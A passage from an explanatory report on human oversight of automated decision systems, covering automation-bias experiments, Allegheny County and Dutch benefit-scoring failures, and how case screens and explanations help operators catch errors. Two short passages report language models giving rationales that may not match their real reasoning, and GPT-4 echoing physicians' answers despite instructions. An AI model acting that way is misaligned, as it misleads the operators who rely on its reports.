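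Even with these limits, the experiment is good evidence against making front-line staff responsible for noticing a decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice it, using tools that track changes in the share of abnormal findings and the mix of patients. The example office would give this job to its monitoring team, which would track all decisions statistically.

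### How far experience helps with single errors

A single wrong output is a fairer test of an operator because the case itself may contain evidence that the output is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

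| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who watched them only then could not have told who would resist wrong ones. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced group was right less than half the time. The size of the drop is unlikely to be the same in a clinic because, as Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

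Later results are mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% of the scans with or without the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

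Experience seems to give less protection when the system fails to mark a problem. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had not marked. The readers' median detection rate on these was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also settled slightly less often on the images when they used the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they did better with the AI than without it. The study is small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it gives the example office a reason to hide the system's verdict from staff who are asked to check applications that the system passed.

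Operators who see an error do not always override the system either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, scored the trainees' image ratings separately from their decisions about patient management. When the AI's estimate was wrong and the trainee had rated the image correctly, the trainee still changed the patient's management to fit the AI in 19.4% of cases. Assigning single errors to operators therefore assumes that they will act on errors as well as recognise them.

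### Why failures stay hidden

A good record gives operators a sensible reason to check a system less closely, but it only describes the past, and software can change suddenly without looking any different. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own population. A monitoring team should run these tests, because operators who trust the system are less likely to notice a change.

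A stated accuracy figure affects what people do when they disagree with the system. Take a participant in the heart-sound experiment who is right 80% of the time alone, and assume that the participant and the AI make errors independently. If the AI is 96% accurate, it is right in six out of seven disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible. If its accuracy has fallen to 50%, it is right in only one out of five. In both cases the participant sees the same kind of disagreement, believes the AI is 96% accurate, and cannot tell whether it is.

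An up-to-date accuracy figure might not help much, because overall accuracy can barely change when a system fails at its main task. If the example office's system wrongly passed 200 applications instead of 100, it would miss half of those that need action, but its accuracy would fall only from 92% to 91%. A system that flagged nothing would be 96% accurate.

Operators could correct a false impression if they learned how their cases turned out, but they often don't find out. Without outcomes, they can't tell from experience whether a flag they followed was correct. In the heart-sound experiment, each trial ended after the participant's ratings, without showing the correct answer. In the example office, an operator who releases a payment may never hear of the case again, and one who confirms a flag may hear only if the applicant appeals.

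However, outcomes alone may not be enough. In each of two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

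In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Because they treated more of the first group, about 19 of its 30 patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 in the second, which would make the worthless label appear right. The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale of 0 to 100, at 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

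The 118 doctors in the second experiment did not have that excuse. In that experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The doctors still rated the drug at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest. To notice that the drug had no effect, they would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but the cases arrived one at a time in random order.

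Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease and may have assumed that somebody had already validated the labels. But they also rated the drug wrongly, even though they had seen the recoveries they needed to correct their ratings.

The example office produces misleading evidence in a similar way. It investigates flagged applications and pays the rest, so nearly all the problems it finds are in flagged applications, and the system seems to be flagging the right ones. Sending outcomes back to operators one by one would probably not correct this. The monitoring team also needs the outcomes, for both passed and flagged applications, because it can compare the two groups.

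## Showing the evidence behind a single decision

The case screen, the page where an operator reviews an application, largely determines how easily the operator can get at evidence that the model lacked or misread.

Suppose the example office receives wage figures from employers through a payroll feed. One day in March the feed fails, and the office's software records every missing wage as zero. One of that day's applicants works in a bakery, earns €1,400 a month and pays €650 in rent. The model receives an income of €0. In past cases, people who paid rent without any recorded income often had undeclared work, so the system flags the application. The operator might see either of these screens:

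| Part of the screen | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Application form: wages €1,400, rent €650. Payslip attached. | The same |
| Income the model used | €0 (payroll feed, 9 March) | **No data received on 9 March. The model used €0 instead.** Last figure received: €1,400 on 9 February. |
| Output | Check this applicant's income. About 3 in 10 flags turn out to be right. | The same |
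| What the system does not consider | Payslips, letters, phone calls | The same |
| Consequence | The payment is on hold. If you confirm the flag, the applicant will not get it. | The same |

The mark shows the operator that the gap is in the office's own data and that the payslip is the best evidence available. Without the mark, the applicant looks dishonest because the payroll record seems to contradict the form, and a conscientious operator might even suspect a forged payslip.

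If the failure adds 40 wrong flags that day, each of the five operators gets eight on top of the usual ten. An operator who sees the same mark eight times in a day has good reason to report the feed. Without the mark, the operator would just see eight applicants whose statements seem inconsistent. The mark doesn't help with applications that the system wrongly passes because a zero hid an undeclared job, since no operator opens them.

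### What belongs on the case screen

The source records matter most because they can settle the case. Operators should be able to open the originals, such as a payslip, directly from the case screen. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of child-protection workers, found that human oversight of an algorithm can make decisions more efficient and more equitable. It suggests that people may have information the algorithm lacks and may care about more than accuracy.

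*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors saw a risk score alongside the standard case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Because the trial tested what a score adds to the records, it does not show how supervisors would have done with a score alone.

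The screen should show the model's inputs next to the records, with the date and origin of each input. It cannot show them all, since a model may use hundreds (a tool in Douglas County, Colorado, uses 460). The example office could show the few that an operator can check against a document, such as income, rent and household size, and keep the rest one click away. Explanation methods can help to choose which inputs to show, but an operator does not need them to see that €0 and €1,400 do not match.

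The screen can mark missing or default values only if the software keeps "no data" separate from "zero" all the way from the feed to the operator. If a database converts one into the other along the way, the screen can't mark the missing values. A real zero should also look different from a missing value, for example "€0, confirmed by payroll".

The output needs to be explained in plain words because a score can easily mislead. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes the Douglas County screen, which showed a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, beside a chart of how often children with each score were removed from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal, although 20 out of 20 sounds close to certain. The chance was less than 5% for scores below 9.

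Even with the chart, the scores had little influence. The researchers studied transcripts of staff meetings about 207 maltreatment reports. Staff had the score during some of these discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. The researchers found only two cases in which staff changed a decision because of a high score.

A plain-language label also has to name the outcome the tool predicts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Allegheny County (2019) described it as predicting whether a child would later enter foster care, but the county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The difference matters because, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) explain in *Leveraging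 Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, some children are at risk but need help that would not separate the family. If a display labels the chance of foster care as "risk", a call screener could take a low score to mean that such a child is safe.

The output should also tell the operator what to do, because "check this applicant's income" is an easier task to do well than "review this application". In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. When they discussed what an oversight screen should offer, they wanted a clear understanding of their task and some insight into the AI's abilities and decisions. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful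 and to exchange views with colleagues and the AI. However, the participants had tried the job only once, and the researchers did not test whether meeting these wishes would help catch more errors.

The screen should list what the system does not consider, because that is where the operator is most likely to know better. Douglas County caseworkers often said they disagreed with a score because the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for the context. People stop reading a fixed list after a week, so the example office could instead show only the omissions relevant to each file: "This applicant sent a letter on 4 March. The model does not read letters."

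The screen ends with the consequences for the applicant, including how long the payment has been on hold and what each button will do. Operators need to know what a confirmation leads to in order to judge how much evidence it requires, even though this information could tempt a sympathetic operator to release payments that should stay on hold.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016, screeners have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them. In the first version, two models used administrative records to predict whether each child would be placed outside the home and whether somebody would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child's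 placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

Then some families got the wrong score because a fault made database queries return zero for some of the inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores up to December 2017 and compared them with what screeners had seen. Most were equal or very close, but some were far off.

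| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Shown score 11 to 15, correct score higher | Nearly 60% |
| Shown score 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |
| Shown as mandatory, all | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory, label wrong | 57% |

Screeners therefore compensated for many scores that were too low, and investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners were right to do so. Among the screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

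Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. A wrong "mandatory" label still led to an investigation more than half the time, and below the highest scores there was no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates. A wrong flag in the example office is also an overestimate, so its operators have to make the kind of correction that the Allegheny screeners made least well.

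De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the screeners' success. First, screeners still had the information from the phone call and had time to check the county's data system, which held the correct history even when the model received zeros. Second, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

The second reason may not last, because experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. This helps when the scores are right, but probably not when a database is returning zeros.

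The Allegheny screen showed only a score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways in which showing the inputs could have changed the result. Screeners might have noticed the zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary, stopped opening the original records, and missed more of the families the score underestimated. This second risk is the best argument for showing inputs beside the original records rather than instead of them. Marking missing values would probably not have been enough, because a zero returned in error looks the same as a correct one until someone checks the record.

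The study was retrospective, so the researchers could not vary the screen or the staff's experience, and their explanations are informed guesses based partly on conversations with county staff. Some scores also differed because facts such as the alleged abuser's identity changed later, though the researchers think this mattered less than the fault.

Screeners can correct cases without finding the fault. When a score is too low, the family's records indicate more risk than the score does. A screener who read the records and ignored the score would have screened in more of these families without suspecting an error.

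The county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018, and the county's public page describes the tool as still in use. Evidence about its fairness is mixed. Rittenhouse (2026) found that it reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening decisions and removals from home. However, US Justice Department lawyers had urged people to file complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023). HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that analysed the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that some of the tool's inputs cast lasting suspicion on families.

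According to the advocacy group NCCPR (2026), a federal judge has refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple whose child the county removed. Their lawyers say a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The court has not ruled on whether this happened. If it did, the caseworker gave the parents a label they could not answer instead of a specific record they could dispute.

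### What Dutch reviewers were not told

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be incorrect. According to a 2020 investigation by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare. Each month staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications to check by hand, and the tax authority could hold back payment in the meantime.

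The staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the staff did not know why the system had selected a case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also reports that they received no information about the reasons, but it relies on the same investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

Reviewers could get other evidence by looking at what the applicant had entered, telephoning, asking for documents or inviting the applicant to the counter. But they didn't know what had made the application look suspicious, so they had to search all of it, and a thorough search of a childcare application may well turn up some small irregularity. A reviewer who started from a mistaken score could therefore still find a problem, and under the rules of the time, a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the tax authority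 to reclaim all earlier benefits.

Until October 2018, not being Dutch raised an applicant's risk score. A scorecard from May 2018 gave 8 points for one value of the nationality indicator, evidently "not Dutch", and minus 1 for the other. It also gave 8 points when nationality was missing or unknown, so a blank field could make an applicant look as risky as a foreign nationality did. The scorecard already listed missing values separately, so marking them for the reviewer would have been easy. A reviewer who saw "nationality: 8 points" in a single file could also have asked why nationality was included, even though unequal treatment usually shows only across many cases.

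When a reviewer labelled a parent a fraudster, the consequences could also go beyond that decision. According to Amnesty International, if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. Before a reviewer applies a label, the case screen should show what the label will trigger.

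The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The trade publication Computable reports that the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

A better screen would not have prevented the scandal. Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of it, alongside harsh rules and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks. Some of the worst targeting of applicants did not involve the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A later parliamentary inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud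 Policy and Public Service Provision*.

Neither the Dutch reviewers nor the Allegheny screeners saw the reasons for a score. The screeners assessed every report that the law left to their judgment, whatever its score, and each report came with a caller's account of what had happened. The Dutch reviewers, however, received applications because the model had selected them. The example office is closer to the Dutch case, so its operators have a greater need than the screeners to know what led the system to flag a case.

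### Which to show first

An operator who sees the system's answer first may read the records to find support for it. Cognitive forcing aims to prevent this, for example by having people give their own answer before they see the system's. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues with applying it to overreliance on AI. It does not always work, as the heart-sound experiment showed.

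In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. In both groups, the AI was also meant to produce a comparison of where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

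Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

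That result is good evidence about how to benefit from an accurate AI, but weak evidence about oversight. The AI was more accurate than physicians working without it, so anything that moved them towards its answers tended to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant wrong answers to test whether physicians would catch them, so the order that works best with an accurate system could still be the worst for noticing that a system is bad.

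Answering first also has the advantage of leaving a record. Because the second group had written down their own answers, the researchers could see that scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 8%. Nobody can calculate those figures for people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

The trial also found that the AI's second opinion was not very independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI sometimes followed the physician even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. An office that asks a language model for a second opinion should therefore not show it the human's answer.

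The example office cannot fully hide its system's answer, because the operators' queue contains only flagged applications. It could mix in some unflagged applications, as DWP does with its control group, but that would add to the workload. Hiding only the model's inputs at first would take less work. The operator opens the payslip and enters the applicant's monthly income, and the screen then shows the model's figure beside it. For the bakery worker, the operator would enter €1,400 and the screen would show €0.

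Here the operator judges a fact before seeing the model's version of it, and a payslip is much easier to interpret than a heart sound. This should make operators less likely to defer to the model when they are right, though the office would need to test that. It would also catch an unmarked false zero, as in Allegheny County.

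## Explaining a decision so that its errors show

An operator with ten flags a day cannot check every input against a document. An explanation, meaning extra information about why the system produced an output, can show the operator where to look first. Experiments give only limited support to the common hope that a bad explanation will also reveal a bad decision.

### Which inputs weighed most

For systems that work from records, a common explanation is a list of the inputs that most affected the decision. Such lists often use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here, each input gets a share of the difference between an applicant's score and the average score.

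The example office's system wrongly recorded the bakery worker's income as €0. Suppose the score is the model's estimate of the chance that an application needs action. The average score is 4%, and the bakery worker's is 34%. For simplicity, suppose only two inputs matter, the recorded income and the rent of €650. The score would be 10% with the income alone and 6% with the rent alone. An input's contribution therefore depends on whether the calculation adds it first or second, and its Shapley value is the average of those two contributions.

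| Order | Income adds | Rent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 6 points (4% to 10%) | 24 points (10% to 34%) |
| Rent first | 28 points (6% to 34%) | 2 points (4% to 6%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 points | 13 points |

The two values add up to 30 points, the gap between 4% and 34%. Three inputs would have six possible orders, but the 460 inputs of the Douglas County tool would have too many to go through, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that both methods only approximate how the model reached its output.

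The operator can check each listed value against a document. Here income is at the top of the list, and the payslip shows that the figure is wrong. But the list also gives 13 points to the rent, so an operator could waste time checking the tenancy agreement, even though the rent figure is correct and would add only 2 points by itself.

The list also doesn't show what the score would be if the income were correct, although people readily read such predictions into it. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations, four participants took the sign and size of an input's contribution as evidence of which way to change that input. That doesn't follow, because a contribution describes the effect of the current value, not of a different one.

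### Image regions, changed outcomes and past cases

The usual explanation for a decision about an image is a heatmap. The most common kind in medical imaging measures how much the output changes with small changes in each pixel, then colours the most sensitive areas. Others come from covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. A doctor can use a heatmap to check whether the system relied on the lung or on something beside it.

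*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) notes that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not which feature in that part. A coloured patch on the lung looks reassuring whether the model responded to fluid or to a flaw in the image. The paper also cites research in which many heatmap methods produced pictures that did not depend on the underlying model.

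A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Software can find one by altering the case until the output changes. For the bakery worker, it might read: "With a recorded income of €900 or more, the system would not have flagged this application." The operator sees €1,400 on the payslip, and so has good reason to release the payment.

The explanation gives only one such change, though a lower rent might also have prevented the flag. It doesn't show that more income always lowers the score. Four participants in *Explanation Navigator* drew this kind of conclusion from the direction of the change, and participants also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant would hold for others.

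A system can also show similar cases from its training data, so that the operator can judge whether they resemble the new one. In the example office, these might be old applications that staff stopped. If staff were wrong to stop them, the comparison would make repeating their mistake look justified.

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the length of pregnancies from ultrasound images. Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar images from the training data as an explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but some did worse with them than without them, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

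### Reasons written by a language model

Some developers use a language model to turn a scoring model's list of weighted inputs into prose. The prose is easier to read, but it adds no evidence and may add mistakes. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether such texts make a forecasting model's output easier to predict. A judge predicted whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same after the three most influential inputs changed. The judge was right 53% of the time with the list alone and 58% with both the list and the text, a difference that could be due to chance.

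In other systems, the language model proposes the answer itself and writes out its reasons. These can give an operator something to check, such as a quoted rule or a step in an argument. But the model produces the reasons as it produces any other text, so they may not describe the computation behind the answer. A model could recommend holding a payment because of a foreign surname, then produce a sensible paragraph about rent in which every sentence might be true. The operator should therefore treat written reasons as an argument to test against the file, not as a record of what happened inside the model.

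### What people did with wrong advice

For oversight, the important question is whether explanations lead people to reject more of the wrong outputs. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 study in which 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. Four of the twelve recommendations were wrong.

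Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with one of three kinds: a "placebo" explanation with almost no information, a list of the four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the recommendation most, or relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. The researchers scored each choice from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), using ratings by five experts. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice.

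| What came with the recommendation | Score when it was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of aspects that weighed most | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when given wrong advice with the list than when given no advice. Their choices were not significantly different when they were given wrong advice alone instead of wrong advice with the list. The experiment therefore shows that the list failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but not that it made their choices worse.

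Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose, perhaps because two thirds of the recommendations were right.

Explanations that showed a more obvious fault did not help people much either. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital clinicians judged why patients could not breathe properly. The clinicians saw case descriptions with chest X-rays, and half also saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for such a model highlighted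 signs of age, such as low bone density, and areas outside the lungs.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them.

One alternative to adding an explanation to a complicated model is to use a simple model that people can read in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw its formula, with either two or eight inputs. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom,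 so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But when the model overpriced an apartment with a strange layout, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the excessive price than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange layout.

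In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown a formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. This somewhat supports having the example office's operators enter an applicant's income before they see the model's figure. However, the participants were online workers who had much less at stake than a caseworker.

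### Results since 2025

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people classified cases. Across comparisons with 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to AI advice raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, a very small gain. The gain was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which could have been chance, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Explanations that listed weighted inputs helped slightly more than those that showed similar cases, and counterfactuals did not help on average, but the differences between types were not statistically significant.

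Haag measured overall accuracy, which can rise because people accept more good advice, even if they catch no more bad advice. Single trials often have the same limitation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. With heatmaps it reached 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review also describes a trial in which 118 non-experts understood and trusted counterfactuals more than two other kinds of explanation. Given Haag's average for counterfactuals, staff liking a kind of explanation is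 not a good reason for an office to choose it.

Written reasons have produced the most encouraging results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that got 60% of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, while those who also saw reasons from a language model corrected 47.5% and accepted more of the right ones. The group that saw reasons had an overall accuracy of 72.5%, higher than the AI's.

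The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles. The 20 participants who saw written reasons corrected only 16% of the AI's wrong answers. This was the lowest rate for any format, although the differences between formats could be due to chance. In another study, with 27 people, explanations raised confidence in the answers but not their accuracy.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasons from GPT-4 scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians correct the AI's errors.

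The trial's more detailed figures give only weak support to that conclusion. They are better evidence that step-by-step prompting improves advice than that it improves oversight. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When every format was equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasons gave no significant advantage. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists adopted the wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, about as often as with the standard answer.

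### When checking costs less than redoing the work

A person who receives an answer from a system can accept it, do the work again, or use the explanation to check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. If using the explanation to check the answer takes as much effort as redoing the work, the explanation makes little difference, and many people will accept the answer without checking it.

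They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI chose the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route made participants accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, where finding the way unaided took less effort. Later studies found that explanations helped more when they were easier to check, and that people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

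Fok and Weld similarly argue that an explanation helps someone decide a case only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring a large network with three colours so that no connected points match can take a long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let the person check the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but plain answers with confidence scores worked too. The pattern is striking, but it illustrates their argument more than it tests it, because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and one of the five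 is the maze research.

Most of the other experiments are consistent with the idea that explanations help when they make a decision easier to check. A reader can't tell from a pricing formula whether an apartment is worth the price, or from a list of facts from a patient's history whether a drug is suitable. In a logic question, the reader can check each written step against the text, but in a visual puzzle the reader first has to translate the words back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving it. Haag's small average gain also fits the idea that most explanations don't make checking easier, although Haag did not sort the studies that way.

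Jabbour's heatmaps are harder to reconcile with the argument. A clinician can see within seconds that a coloured area lies outside the lungs, yet the heatmaps barely helped. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. Another likely reason is that a bad explanation does not settle the diagnosis. An 82-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model predicted it from the patient's bones, so a clinician who dismisses the prediction still has to diagnose the patient.

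A check therefore has to be easy to do, but that is not enough. It also has to give evidence of whether the answer is right, and the operator has to recognise when the answer has failed the check.

### Choosing an explanation by the type of failure

Suppose an operator in the example office needs 30 minutes to fully review a flagged application, or five hours for ten, and two minutes to compare one income figure with a payslip. An explanation that directs the operator to the right document could save most of those five hours, but which document is right depends on the failure.

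| Failure | Explanation to show | What the operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Short list of the inputs that weighed most, with values and dates | Whether each value matches its document |
| Correct inputs, wrong conclusion | What would have changed the outcome | Whether the decisive fact has an innocent cause |
| Prediction based on the wrong part of an image | Heatmap, after training with good and bad examples | Whether the highlighted area is relevant, then the image itself |
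| Use outside the intended scope | Most similar past cases | Whether they are the same kind of case |
| Misapplied written rule | Written reasons that quote the rule and the file | Whether the quotations are accurate and support the decision |
| Drift, more errors about one group, or a wrong goal | None on the case screen | Nothing; the monitoring team looks for these across many cases |

Operators can't tell in advance which failure they face, so the office could put the list of inputs first, which takes the least time to check, and the counterfactual directly below it. These choices follow from the argument about the effort of checking, not from a trial of the whole scheme, so the office would have to test them with its own operators.

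For the applicant whose income jumped in March because of a one-off holiday payment, the list shows the March income of €2,300 as the input that weighed most. The operator opens the payslip and finds the same figure. If the screen showed nothing else, the flag would now look more justified, because the jump is real.

The counterfactual reads: "With a March income below €1,900, the system would not have flagged this application." This applicant normally earns €1,500, so the operator now only has to find out where the extra €800 came from. The payslip lists €800 of holiday pay on a separate line, and the operator releases the payment. If the payslip had no such line and the employer could not account for the money, the application would need the full 30 minutes.

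## Showing how sure the system is and where it should not be used

An explanation can show an operator where to look first, but not how much to doubt the flag. For that, the operator needs to know how often similar flags have been right. Many systems produce a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely an output is to be right. The score is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs scored 90% are right, about 60% of those scored 60% are right, and so on.

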